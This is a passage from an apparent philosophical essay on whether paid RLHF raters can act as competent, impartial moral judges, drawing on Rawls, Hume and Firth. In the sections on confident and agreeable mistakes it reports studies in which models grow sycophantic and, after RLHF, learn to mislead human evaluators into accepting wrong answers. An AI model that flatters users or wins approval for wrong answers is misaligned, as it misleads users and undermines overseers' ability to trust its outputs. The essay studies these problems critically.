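Rawls's standard is easier to apply. The average intelligent person doesn't know how ibuprofen and lisinopril interact, so a judge can be competent without knowing it. But she has to find out before she judges, because *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* counts only judgments made after a careful inquiry into the facts and after everyone concerned has had a chance to speak. A rater who only reads the two responses has made no inquiry, and she can't ask the man how often he takes the tablets. An ordinary comparison therefore fails Rawls's condition, though a developer could partly fix this by letting raters look things up.

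What average people know also changes over time. Loeb (1995) raised a similar problem for theories that define a person's good as whatever she would want if she had enough information. If "enough" means the science of her own day, what is good for her implausibly depends on the century she lives in. Rawls can more easily accept that judges' knowledge changes, because he mostly treats judges as a source of evidence. He can say that a sensible person in 1800 who approved of bleeding a feverish child was a competent judge but was wrong.

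Practice of Hume's sort would help a rater notice padding, evasion and false warmth. But a critic of epics has the whole poem in front of her, while much of what makes a medical answer good or bad is outside the text, such as whether it is true and what it leads people to do. A rater might read ten thousand such answers and become very good at telling which ones sound right without finding out which ones were dangerous.

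### Confident and agreeable mistakes

Raters seem to err in predictable directions, so their ignorance does more damage than it would if their errors were random. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write answers that varied in how assertive they sounded, then asked people to look for errors. An assertive tone skewed how often people noticed factual mistakes. People also gave factual accuracy too little weight in their overall preference scores. The same paper offers preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models disproportionately more assertive.

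Raters also favour responses that agree with the user. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to affirm what the user believes at the expense of truth or good judgment. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, Perez and colleagues found that it tends to increase with model size, and Sharma and colleagues found it in several commercial assistants. Sharma's group also found in existing preference data that a response was more likely to be preferred if it matched the user's views, so the ratings contribute to the behaviour. In the ibuprofen case, A has this advantage because it tells the man what he already thinks.

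Having users rate the answers to their own questions might not solve this. The man knows how often he takes ibuprofen, but A agrees with him, so he is probably the easiest person for it to persuade.

A small bias in the ratings can become a large one in the model. Shapira and colleagues, whose analysis Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe, use the Bradley–Terry formula. They find, roughly, that training makes a model more sycophantic if, among the responses it would already produce, those that endorse the user's view score higher on average than the rest. Suppose two responses are equally good and equally likely under the reference model, and raters pick the agreeable one 57% of the time. A low $\beta$ amplifies this bias, as it did the majority for honesty about the wedding dress. With $\beta = 0.1$, the trained model gives the agreeable answer about 94% of the time.

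Checking whether raters agree with each other won't catch this. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make that point about distortions raters share because they work under the same conditions, and it applies equally to a liking most people share.

A model under this kind of training may also get better at winning approval for wrong answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers to programming problems and questions about long passages were correct, then compared these judgments with known answers. After RLHF, the models were more convincing but no more accurate. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and by 18.3% on the programming problems.

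These numbers come from models that are now several generations old, and they don't show how often a current model would mislead a rater. But the incentive that produced them remains, because RLHF rewards whatever raters approve of, and a more capable model has more ways to earn approval without being right. Wen's group used a standard training procedure and didn't set out to make the models deceptive, which makes the result more worrying than if they had rewarded deception directly.

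### What raters believe about the model

Raters need to know about the system they are rating, as well as about the user. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better if the car drives perfectly, so a rater who assumes that it does will prefer that road. If the trained car then drives it imperfectly, it may go over the edge.

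The usual theory assumes that raters judge an action by what a perfect agent would do next. Dandekar and colleagues propose that raters judge it by what they believe the actual agent would do next. In their account, a rater's ideal beliefs are those that lead to the choices that train the best possible policy. These beliefs are accurate about the agent's abilities, including its weaknesses. Dandekar and colleagues use them only as a point of reference, because nobody could work them out exactly in advance. Doing so might require knowing everything about the environment and the training method.

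They then put a limit on the cost of being wrong. Let $\delta$ be the largest gap between the rater's estimate of how well an action would turn out and the estimate she ought to have. Let $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that each further step into the future keeps. Then

$$J_{\text{actual}} \;\geq\; J_{\text{ideal}} - \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma},$$

where $J$ is the total reward the trained agent can expect. If $\gamma = 0.9$, a misjudgment of one point can cost at most ten points in total. If $\gamma = 0.99$, so that the distant future matters more, it can cost up to a hundred. The proof assumes that raters choose without random error and that the agent learns a separate rule for every situation. A language model doesn't work like that, since training it on one prompt changes its behaviour on others.

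The researchers also tested this in a less tidy setting, where a simulated agent crossed a small grid with cliffs on it. The agent moved at random some fraction of the time, and a simulated rater chose between paths assuming that this fraction was different. The table gives the agent's average score after training.

| Rater assumes | Agent never random | Random 10% | Random 30% | Random 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
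| Never random | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| Random 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| Random 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| Random 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

In three of the four columns, the agent did best when the rater's belief was true. A rater who overrated a clumsy agent taught it to walk close to the cliffs, and it often fell off. The exception was the agent that moved at random 10% of the time, which did better when the rater believed it was perfect (3.11) than when the rater believed correctly that it wasn't (1.47).

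Dandekar and colleagues also tested whether real people's beliefs affect their choices. They recruited 259 people and showed some of them a video of a simulated car driving well, others a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, and the rest no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. In each pair, one clip showed faster driving and the other more cautious driving, all of it legal. After attention checks and random removals to even up the groups, 46 people remained in each. Those who had seen the crash chose the cautious clip more often than those who had seen the good driving ($p = 0.015$).

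The effect was small, and the people who saw no video didn't differ significantly from either of the other groups. The researchers also counted only answers that people gave with extremely high confidence, because they worried that low confidence on such platforms often means someone is rushing. That worry is reasonable, but the rule also excluded people who were genuinely unsure. The study shows that a single video can change people's choices about driving. It is plausible, but still a guess, that chatbot raters respond in the same way.

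Suppose a third response to the man with the bad knee offers to work out a safe dose from his weight and his latest kidney tests. A rater who thinks the model is good at this might prefer that response to one that sends him to a pharmacist, but a rater who has seen chatbots make arithmetic mistakes would not.

Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about a model's known limits and showing them representative samples of its current behavior. A developer that showed only the model's best work could steer raters toward whatever verdicts it wanted, and they would have no way of noticing.

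### Rating after the outcome

Raters could also judge an answer after seeing its consequences. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that ordinary preference training goes wrong because raters have to predict those consequences, and the answer itself influences their predictions. If a shop assistant falsely tells you that a camera has every feature you want, you will rate the assistant higher in the shop than after you try the camera.

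Waiting for real consequences would take too long, so Liang and colleagues simulated them. Before the rater judged an answer, a language model generated a plausible continuation of the story, such as the customer buying the camera and finding that a feature was missing. They tested this on chatbots that gave advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. Models trained on ratings given after these simulated outcomes served people better than models trained on immediate ratings, both in simulations and when human participants evaluated them. Liang and colleagues also argue that the method helps even when the simulated outcomes come from the AI system's own picture of the world, because an answer can no longer get a higher rating merely because it makes the rater expect good things.

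Showing raters simulated outcomes is probably the most direct way to supply the knowledge of consequences they lack, but it can go wrong when bad advice usually turns out fine. Suppose answer A tells a man to keep taking ibuprofen, and this advice harms one user in fifty. Raters who each see one simulated outcome, and judge by that alone, will see him feeling well 49 times out of 50. A will then win 98% of its comparisons, and the Bradley–Terry formula won't reflect how serious the harm is in the other 2%. Raters would need to see the range of possible outcomes, with some idea of how likely each one is.

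Knowing the outcome also settles less when the question is moral. If the sister wears the dress and has a lovely day, does that show it was right to lie to her? A rater who knew how the wedding went would still have to decide how much honesty matters when a lie does no harm.

### Looking things up

Some of what raters don't know is easy to find. A rater with a search engine and a few minutes could confirm B's warning about the kidneys, and a pharmacist would already know it. Developers can also give raters a model that points out possible mistakes. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model to criticise code. On naturally occurring errors in model-written code, people preferred its criticisms to those of human reviewers 63% of the time. The critic model also reported problems that didn't exist, but it did so less often when a person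 worked with it.

The same approach could work for medical claims, where there are textbooks to consult. But a rater who can't judge the answer may not be able to judge the criticism either, and raters who like confident answers will presumably like confident criticisms. The approach also can't supply facts that no reference work contains. No search would tell the rater how old the man is, or how frightened he would be to hear that his painkiller might damage his kidneys.

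### Could one mind know enough?

Even an observer with unlimited access to facts may be unable, in principle, to judge which life would be best for someone. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, criticizes the view that what is good for a person is whatever she would want if she were fully informed. To be fully informed about her possible lives, she would have to know what each is like from the inside. Sobel argues that nobody could know this about all of them at once in a way that would let her compare them fairly.

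If she lived the lives one after another and remembered each, the earlier lives would change how she experienced the later ones. After a life as a celebrated pianist, she couldn't learn what it is like to be content in a village without ever having wanted to leave it, because she would remember her fame. If she instead forgot each life before starting the next and regained all the memories at the end, her verdicts from inside the lives might conflict, because each life would have taught her to value different things. It isn't clear why her view at the end should overrule the others. She might also find ordinary human lives so limited that she would see little point in any of them. Sobel concludes that we can value things as we do partly because of the limits that full information removes. The philosopher Connie Rosati raised a similar objection the following year.

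There are decent replies. We make rough comparisons between lives all the time, and a theory of a person's good may not need perfect ones. If some fully informed versions of a woman would choose the village and others the concert hall, perhaps neither life is better for her. One could also say that she can assess a life from detailed knowledge of it, without experiencing it.

Sobel and Rosati were writing about what is good for one person, but their objection also applies to Firth, whose observer has to grasp vividly how things are for everyone an act affects. Firth can stipulate a mind large enough to hold all those facts. But the mother in the care home dispute may dread moving because she has only ever lived in one house, and an observer who has vividly imagined every house and every life would find it hard to see the move as she does. Firth could answer that the observer only has to know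 what her dread is like, not share it. I think this answer works for the dread, but Firth also requires the observer to be otherwise normal, and it is hard to say what normal human feeling would be like in a mind that had imagined everyone's feelings.

Rawls mostly avoids this problem because he asks a judge to imagine only the interests that conflict in the case at hand, which may be just two or three. Hume relies on the joint verdict of several critics, so no single critic has to appreciate everything. Smith's spectator also has less to do than Firth's observer. Ben-Moshe stresses that it considers each person's interests in the context of that person's own perspective, rather than merging everyone's desires into a single system as if they belonged to one person.

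This suggests that a group of raters including someone with kidney disease, someone who nursed a parent and someone who has had to calm frightened patients will know more about how answers affect people than any one of them could. It doesn't settle how to combine their judgments.

### The standard that raters could meet

No rater could meet Firth's standard. Raters could try to predict the ideal observer's reactions, as Kawall thinks people can, but they would still have the same gaps in their knowledge. Even if they predicted correctly, it may be a mistake to train a model on verdicts based on facts it will never have.

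Raters can meet Hume's standard when they judge qualities they can see in the text itself, such as whether an answer is clear, tactful or padded, and experienced raters may be rather good at this. But this skill does not protect them from being misled by a false claim that is stated confidently.

Rawls's standard is the one worth aiming for. Many raters already have the general knowledge it requires, and a developer could provide much of the rest by giving them sources, telling them who tends to ask such questions, and showing them what the model gets wrong. Raters still couldn't hear from the user, so a rater who thinks the right answer depends on how often the man takes his ibuprofen should be able to say so, and to prefer a response that asks him.

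## Whether paid raters can be impartial

A rater can know everything relevant to a case and still judge it unfairly. Ideal-judge theories therefore require judges to be impartial, but "impartial" covers at least four demands, and someone can meet one while failing another. People judging the care home case could fail in all four ways.

| Demand on the judge | Who makes it | Who would fail it |
|---|---|---|
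| No personal stake in the verdict | Firth, Rawls | The brother, if he expected to inherit the house |
| Freedom from strong passion | Firth | The brother, if he is still angry about their childhood |
| Freedom from prejudice | Hume | A neighbour who assumes that daughters should nurse their parents |
| Equal care for every interest in conflict | Rawls | A friend of the daughter who never thinks about what the mother is losing |

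A rater can be impartial in the plain sense without being a good judge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) discusses the philosopher Bernard Gert's definition, on which a person is impartial toward a group, in some respect, if what she does in that respect doesn't depend on which members gain or lose. A rater who chooses between answers by tossing a coin meets this definition, but her ratings give no information about which answer is better.

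### Pay and the verdict

Raters usually have no stake in the case. The rater who reads about the wedding dress will never meet the sister and gains nothing by siding with the brother. In this respect she is better placed than the family and friends the user might otherwise have asked. Specialists may be an exception, since a pharmacist who compares the two answers about ibuprofen has some professional interest in chatbots that send people to pharmacists.

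A rater's relationship with her employer is more of a problem, because it may conflict with the condition in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* that a judge be safe from the consequences of her verdict. Being paid doesn't in itself violate this condition, since a court judge earns the same salary whichever side wins. The condition fails when a rater's income or future work depends on which answer she picks, as it does under common ways of checking raters.

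Online platforms record what share of a worker's past work clients have accepted. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), an experiment in labelling quotations, hired only people with approval ratings of 95 to 100 percent and tested them on four quotations whose labels earlier raters had strongly agreed on. Under a 95 percent threshold, a worker with a hundred past jobs is excluded if six were rejected, so a client who rejects her work may also keep her from getting other jobs.

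Chatbot developers can add their own checks, such as comparing raters' choices with gold labels, paying bonuses, and removing people who give too many unexpected answers. OpenAI favoured applicants who agreed with its researchers. But according to Coyne, Anthropic's researchers did not filter raters by agreement in their early work and banned only a few who supplied very poor data. They chose raters mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model.

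According to *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of ways to measure agreement among raters, bonuses can improve labels, but how well they work depends on how hard the task is and how clear the criteria are. We would expect this, because a bonus for finding the right answer rewards care, but when nobody has an answer key, as with the wedding dress, a bonus can only reward agreement with the designers or with other raters. A fixed fee per item doesn't favour either answer, but it does reward speed. At $3 an item, a rater who takes fifteen minutes earns $12 an hour, while a careful rater who takes half an hour earns $6.

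*Crowd & Prejudice* (2012) presents a theorem about rewarding raters for agreement without gold labels. If raters share a prejudice unrelated to which answer is better, such as a liking for long answers, there is always an equilibrium in which every rater reports the prejudice instead of what she knows. In an equilibrium, no rater gains by changing only her own behaviour.

For example, suppose two raters earn a bonus whenever they match. Each would find the better answer 80% of the time if she tried, and their mistakes are independent. If both report honestly, they match with probability

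$$0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68.$$

If both raters pick the longer answer, they match every time. If one reports honestly while the other picks the longer answer, they match only half the time, assuming that length is unrelated to quality. A rater would therefore lose money by being the only honest one, and the two can both end up picking the longer answer without communicating.

The theorem doesn't predict that raters will behave this way. Honest reporting is an equilibrium in my example too, because a rater who alone switched to long answers would drop from 68% to 50%. But the prejudiced equilibrium pays better, and a developer who measured agreement would think the raters were doing excellent work.

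*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 346 papers on labelling and found a similar pattern in working life. It describes "performative alignment", in which workers in poorer countries suppress their own views and guess what the client wants because they fear losing their pay. It also reports that volunteers are often more accurate than paid workers on specialised material, but this is weaker evidence against pay because people tend to volunteer for subjects they know about.

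The review covers labelling in general, so it doesn't show how often raters pick a chatbot answer they think is worse. A rater might, for example, think that the sister deserves a kind lie but pick the honest answer because she suspects that the developer wants honesty. On the evidential reading, her choice would count as evidence that honesty is better, when it is only evidence of what she thinks the developer wants.

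### Raters under strain

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Firth's dispassionate observer cannot feel emotions. No rater is like that, and we shouldn't want one to be, because a person who felt nothing would struggle to tell whether an answer was cruel. The serene mind that Hume describes is a more sensible aim for raters.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that raters' work may make serenity difficult. Contractors may move the same people between labelling abusive material and comparing chatbot answers, so distress from one task could affect their work on the other. The answers they compare may be distressing too. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that raters under strain come to prefer intense and immediate emotional validation.

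Suppose the daughter asks whether she was wrong to move her mother. One answer tells her at once that she did nothing wrong. The other acknowledges how hard the decision was and then asks how her mother is settling in. Say that calm raters pick the second answer 65% of the time and strained raters 35% of the time. If strained raters make 30% of the comparisons, the reward model learns from an average of

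$$0.7 \times 0.65 + 0.3 \times 0.35 = 0.56.$$

Raters under constant strain might favor one answer as often as calm raters favor the other. If each group makes half the comparisons, each answer wins 50% of the time, and the calm raters' preference disappears from the data. Collecting more ratings averages out passing moods, but not constant strain.

This is only a hypothesis, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make clear. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who moderate content or label it for safety, and little comes from people who compare answers. Munir and colleagues cite a finding consistent with the hypothesis, that people tagged images by race and weight more often during periods of social unrest. Preference datasets rarely record how long raters had worked or what they had just seen, so outsiders can't easily test the idea.

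### Beliefs and backgrounds

There is much more evidence that raters' backgrounds affect their labels. In 2022 Sap and colleagues studied judgments of toxic (hateful or abusive) language and recorded raters' racial attitudes, beliefs about free speech and conservatism. They found that raters' beliefs and identities influenced the labels, according to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement among raters, lists similar datasets on misogyny in Arabic, chatbot safety and offensive language across cultures.

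In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) hired 828 people in the United States to rate 6,822 posts about eight groups, including Black people, Muslims and women. For each post, three members of the group it was about and three outsiders rated how toxic it would be to that group, on a scale from 1 to 5. For 27.5% of the posts, members and outsiders disagreed about whether the post was toxic. Outsiders generally saw more harm than members did, especially in posts about women, LGBTQ+ people and Black people. With posts about Asians, they more often missed harm that members saw.

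Some of the 27.5% is ordinary disagreement. Raters in this study agreed only moderately about the machine-written posts, so two panels of three people from the same group would also have differed on some of them. The direction of the differences is more informative than the total, because random disagreement wouldn't make outsiders consistently overestimate harm to some groups and underestimate it for another.

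Other studies have found smaller effects. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of the safety of AI-generated images, women gave higher harm scores, and White and non-White raters also scored the images differently. The association was 0.140 for gender and 0.074 for race, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). Munir and colleagues cite an experiment in which changing the make-up of a panel changed 14% of decisions about whether comments were toxic.

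*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) lists political beliefs, along with culture and personality, among the rater characteristics that can bias training data. It also notes that using the majority's label can systematically underrepresent minority raters, and that raters who all do the work well may disagree because their beliefs differ.

None of this shows which raters are prejudiced. Like Hume's critic of a foreign speech, the outsiders in Suvarna's study had to take up other people's point of view. Those who saw too much harm in posts about Black people may have meant well and still failed to do so.

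Political beliefs aren't necessarily prejudices either. A conservative and a liberal could both correct for their leanings, as Rawls asks, but we can't tell whether either did from a choice between A and B.

### People who are not on the screen

A rater could be calm, with no stake and no prejudices, and still not care very much. Brandt raised this worry about Firth's observer, thinking it unclear that "a purely disinterested being would support a moral system at all." Rawls's demand for equal care rules out such a judge.

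Equal care is difficult for raters because the people whose interests conflict aren't equally visible to them. When the daughter asks whether she did wrong, the rater reads her words and learns about the mother only through them. So an answer that comforts the daughter by making light of what the mother has lost may seem simply kind to the rater.

Well-meaning raters can still misjudge what works for other people. A review by Munir and colleagues reports that academic and clinical experts often overestimated how well people with intellectual disabilities would understand simplified texts. Replacing raters with an AI judge might not help, because the review also found that automated evaluations tend to favour the perspective of managers and decision-makers over that of people harmed by their decisions.

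A developer could ask raters to compare the answers twice, once imagining themselves as the daughter and once as the mother. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar test, in which a moral judgment passes only if someone would endorse it from every position, and warns that few judgments, if any, would pass. The exercise would therefore be a poor way to rule out answers, but it would make raters think about the mother.

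### Knowing a harm at first hand

People exposed to a harm often know the most about it, but they also have a stake in what others do about it. Coyne takes standpoint epistemology, the study of how people's social position affects what they can know, to show that often only people in the right position can foresee how a decision will harm them. If raters must have no stake, it seems a developer must exclude its best judges.

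Iris Marion Young went further in 1990, arguing that nobody can fully take up the viewpoint of someone in a different social position, and that nobody has a motive to resolve a moral dilemma unless the outcome matters to them. If she is right, no rater can both understand everyone and have nothing at stake.

Courts handle a similar problem by letting the people involved testify but not sit on the jury. Rawls's requirement of a fair hearing works the same way. Developers could show raters what affected people have written about an answer. If Young is right, raters won't fully understand what they read. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that trying to understand other people's positions may still be worthwhile. It cites Amartya Sen's reading of Adam Smith, which holds that impartial judges should consult people with very different experiences instead of relying on their own circle.

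The stake may also be smaller than it looks. Rawls excludes only immediate and personal gain, and a Muslim rater gains nothing of that kind by calling a post about headscarves toxic. If belonging to a targeted group made people exaggerate, we would expect members to report more harm than outsiders. Suvarna and colleagues found that Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women reported less harm than outsiders did.

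The image study also tested this explanation. When the researchers removed the 350 items about sex and gender, the difference in women's harm scores hardly changed, so women weren't simply reacting to depictions of women. Removing 200 items about race and nationality likewise barely changed the effect for non-White raters.

Munir and colleagues cite research in which raters were more likely to flag hate speech against their own racial group. But those raters may have recognised insults that others missed, which would make their ratings more reliable.

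In Rawls's account, experience of the interests at stake counts in a judge's favour, but race and class don't. He could prefer a rater because she has worn a headscarf to work, but not merely because she is Muslim. Munir and colleagues similarly recommend matching raters to material by experience instead of demographic category. They cite a study in which people with direct experience of a subject were significantly more accurate than paid crowd workers.

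Suvarna and colleagues want developers to treat group members' ratings as the gold standard for detecting toxic language. This is reasonable for detection, since Muslims, for example, are well placed to know whether a post would hurt Muslims. But deciding whether a chatbot should refuse to write the post also involves the interests of the person who asked for it and the people who might read it, and knowing the harm best doesn't settle how much it should count against those interests. Affected people should therefore have a special say about the harm, but the judges who make the final comparison need to consider everyone.

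### Loyalty

Another objection is that partiality is sometimes right. Lange (2022) describes the common view that we owe more to our children, partners and friends than to strangers. Suppose a man with one free afternoon asks a chatbot whether to help his sister move house or to volunteer at a food bank, where he would do more good. If raters must care equally about everyone, they might seem bound to prefer the answer that recommends the food bank.

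But an impartial judge can approve of partial conduct. Brad Hooker distinguishes between applying a rule impartially, using impartial benevolence to decide directly what to do, and assessing the rules themselves from an impartial standpoint. A rater with no connection to the man can think that everyone benefits from living among people who help their own families, and so prefer the answer that lets him help his sister. On Hooker's account, she would not be applying this rule impartially if, for example, her own sympathies led her to excuse women who put their brothers first but not men who did the same for their sisters.

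Some philosophers, known as partialists, think this explanation is wrong. They would say the man should help because she is his sister, and that this reason doesn't depend on any impartial principle. They may be right, but raters who disagree about the explanation could still choose the same answer.

The disagreement matters more when loyalty would seriously harm a stranger. If the man asks how to hide the fact that his sister injured a cyclist while driving drunk, his family may feel he owes her help. Raters with no tie to her are more likely to think of the cyclist. That seems a good reason to want such raters, though a committed partialist might say this reasoning assumes the point in dispute.

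Loyalty is a bigger problem for Firth's ideal observer than for human raters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses whether an ideal observer would be loyal to her country. If she is, people from other countries may not be able to follow her example, and if she is above loyalty, it is unclear how anyone with loyalties could. A rater has family and friends, so she knows what loyalty is like, and she can judge the man's question without being loyal to him.

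### What a better rater pipeline could remove

Raters' stake in pleasing their employer is the easiest source of partiality to reduce, because the developer creates it. A developer could pay raters for the time they actually take and stop paying bonuses for agreement on moral questions. It could remove people only for failures unrelated to their moral views, such as forgetting which answer mentioned a pharmacist. Some poor raters would probably stay longer, and raters who wanted more work would still try to guess what the employer liked. A developer that wants raters to imitate its designers would have no reason to make these changes.

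The developer also has some control over raters' strain. It could keep people who label abusive material away from comparisons for a while, and record their breaks and previous tasks so that researchers can see whether their choices change. It would also need to look at quotas and deadlines.

Changing the rater pipeline can do less about prejudice. Hiring people from more groups changes the mixture of views without making any particular rater fairer. Giving raters more information has had mixed results. When Suvarna and colleagues added invented conversations around the posts they tested, group members and outsiders disagreed less about posts concerning Black people and Asians, but more about posts concerning the other six groups.

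Getting raters to care equally about the mother and the daughter is even harder. A developer could show them the mother's side of the story, but someone would have to imagine it, because the daughter has given only her own.

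## Whether qualification tests can identify competent moral judges

Even a developer that pays raters by the hour, lets them look things up and spares them distressing work has to decide whom to hire. Hume thought that telling good critics from pretenders was a question of fact. Developers take a similar view in practice when they test applicants and hire those who do well. If raters' choices carry moral weight because the raters are competent judges, the test has to identify competent judges.

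### Screening at OpenAI and Anthropic

InstructGPT is an old example, but OpenAI described its test in unusual detail. Ouyang and colleagues gave applicants four exercises. Applicants flagged sensitive passages, meaning anything likely to stir up strong negative feelings, from violence to politics, and ranked several answers to the same prompt. The researchers compared both the flags and the rankings with their own. They also marked applicants' replies to delicate prompts from 1 to 7. Finally, applicants listed the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI couldn't legally hire by demographic group, and it hoped this question would give it a team that together covered many groups.

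The researchers looked for 75% agreement on both the flags and the rankings, and a mark of 6 for the writing. They treated these figures as guides and made the final choice subjectively, using anonymised results.

OpenAI also hired a second set of raters from the same suppliers without testing them. These raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as strongly as the tested ones did, and agreed with one another slightly more often. The test therefore seems to have made little difference on ordinary prompts. It may have mattered more on prompts that called for a moral judgment, but these made up only about 1% of the prompts used to train the reward model.

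Anthropic's early method, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), was much lighter. The researchers began with experienced American raters on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. About 20 people supplied some 80% of the data, so the researchers assessed only those 20. They judged them on the quality of their conversations rather than on agreement, guessing that good writers would also be good at telling which answers were helpful or harmless. The researchers later found that the raters' choices matched their own about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

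Some projects keep checking raters after hiring them. For *BeaverTails* (2023), a set of questions and answers for safety training, reviewers checked batches of raters' work against the research team's standards and accepted a batch only if agreement reached 90%. Earlier, researchers and raters had disagreed about what makes an answer harmless, including how an assistant should discuss gun control and the legalisation of marijuana. With a new team of raters and almost daily discussion of their questions, agreement rose from between 60% and 70% to around 90% in two months.

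*RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of RLHF, lists agreement with other raters and agreement with experts as two standard screens for raters. The largest developers' current practices are hard to determine. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers set their models' values, found no further information from OpenAI about how it hired and prepared raters for GPT-4 or later work.

### Likeness to the designers

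*Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* rules out defining competent judges by the verdicts they reach, because that would make any appeal to those verdicts circular. If a developer hires people because they rank answers as its researchers do, it can't then cite their rankings as evidence that the researchers were right. Agreement with the researchers is enough if raters are meant to extend the designers' judgment, as on Coyne's first model, but it doesn't make them competent moral judges.

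The difference can be large. Suppose the researchers pick the morally better of two answers 70% of the time. One applicant is a better judge than they are and picks it 90% of the time, and her mistakes have no connection with theirs. She matches them whenever both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

$$0.9 \times 0.7 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.66,$$

so she misses the 75% mark. A second applicant has no moral views but is good at guessing the researchers', and she matches them 90% of the time whether they are right or wrong. She passes easily, and by the same sum she picks the better answer only 66% of the time. If the researchers were right 95% of the time, both figures would rise to 86% and both applicants would pass. The test is a good one when the researchers are good judges, but it can't show that they are.

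The rise in agreement to 90% in BeaverTails is ambiguous for the same reason. The raters may have become better at recognising harm, or they may have learned what the research team thought about gun control.

OpenAI's fourth exercise also conflicted with the first two. It asked applicants which groups they understood, which, as Coyne notes, treats them as knowing something the researchers don't. Yet an applicant from Bangladesh who flagged an insult the researchers had never heard of would have lost marks for disagreeing with them.

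Anthropic's method avoids the circularity, since a person can write well whatever she thinks about the wedding dress. But writing well isn't the same as judging fairly or carefully. Anthropic's raters often preferred answers containing web addresses that didn't work, although the researchers had told them that lying isn't helpful. (The researchers hadn't expected them to do much fact-checking.)

### Following the rulebook

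Developers also write instructions for raters, and qualification tests partly measure whether people can follow them. This makes it harder to meet Rawls's seventh condition, which excludes judgments people reach by consciously and systematically applying ethical principles.

The instructions for InstructGPT's final evaluation let raters put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness only if one answer was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medicine or law. The ibuprofen case is medical, so under these rules a rater has to prefer the accurate warning to the false reassurance, whatever she thinks about frightening people. If 95 raters in 100 chose the warning, their agreement would mostly show that they had followed the instructions.

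The rules don't settle the wedding dress case. They forbid answers that mislead the user, but response A misleads only the sister, by recommending a lie. The rater then turns to the guiding principle for borderline cases, which is to ask which answer she would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help her. This requires her own judgment, so her choice could meet the seventh condition. But the question directs her to the customer's interests and leaves out the sister's.

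Ouyang and colleagues first asked raters whether an answer was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the answer. They asked narrower questions instead, such as whether the answer denigrated a protected group. Raters can probably answer narrow questions more consistently, but whoever writes the questions has then already made much of the moral decision.

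Testing people on a rulebook selects for skill in applying it. *Cicero* (2018) describes an early system in which raters argued with one another about the right label. It reports that filtering people by gold labels alone didn't work, because it didn't teach them the rules of a complex task. The designers added a quiz that explained the rules and gave feedback on each answer, and dismissed anyone who kept failing. This is a sensible way to train people for technical labelling, but if the rules are moral ones, passing shows only that someone can report what the rulebook says about a case.

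Some instructions don't cause this problem. Rawls allows judges to use common-sense rules, and telling raters that lying isn't helpful seems to be a rule of that kind. Instructions can also supply facts, such as what ibuprofen does to the kidneys, which help a rater meet Rawls's demand for careful inquiry.

A developer might answer that it trusts its rulebook and wants raters to apply it. Rawls's idea of an explication, which people apply deliberately, allows for this. But someone first has to check whether the rulebook matches what competent judges decide by intuition, and raters who follow it can't provide that check. The developer would need to compare the choices the rules produce with those of a second group of competent people who had never read the rulebook.

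### Removing careless raters

Gold labels on undisputed questions, like the one about poisoning a neighbour's dog, are still a cheap and effective way to catch people who aren't paying attention. Suppose applicants compare 20 such pairs and need 18 correct choices to pass. Someone who clicks at random will pass about once in 5,000 attempts, while someone who slips once in every 50 comparisons will pass 99% of the time.

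It also seems compatible with Rawls's ban on circularity. He says that we can't define competent judges by the principles they accept "at least at the beginning of our inquiry", so we could use a principle later, once we have good independent grounds for it. The developer only loses the ability to cite its remaining raters as evidence about those 20 cases, and nobody needs raters to establish that poisoning the dog is wrong.

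The defence works only if the cases are clear, but the developer chooses them. A gold label on gun control would remove people for their politics. A slave-trading company in 1750 could have drawn up a list of cases that seemed clear to everyone it employed. A safer method is to show candidate cases to outsiders with very different politics and backgrounds, and keep only the cases on which nearly all of them agree. The developer should also ask people who fail the test why they chose as they did, since one of them may have noticed something the designers missed. It should treat all passing scores alike.

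### Doctors, lawyers and generalists

Developers can also rely on tests set by others, by hiring lawyers, doctors and people with PhDs to grade models' answers. Hornstein and Weinberg describe the demand for such graders in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*. They report that Handshake, which began as a job site for college graduates, had increased its annualised revenue from this work from $550 million to nearly $1 billion.

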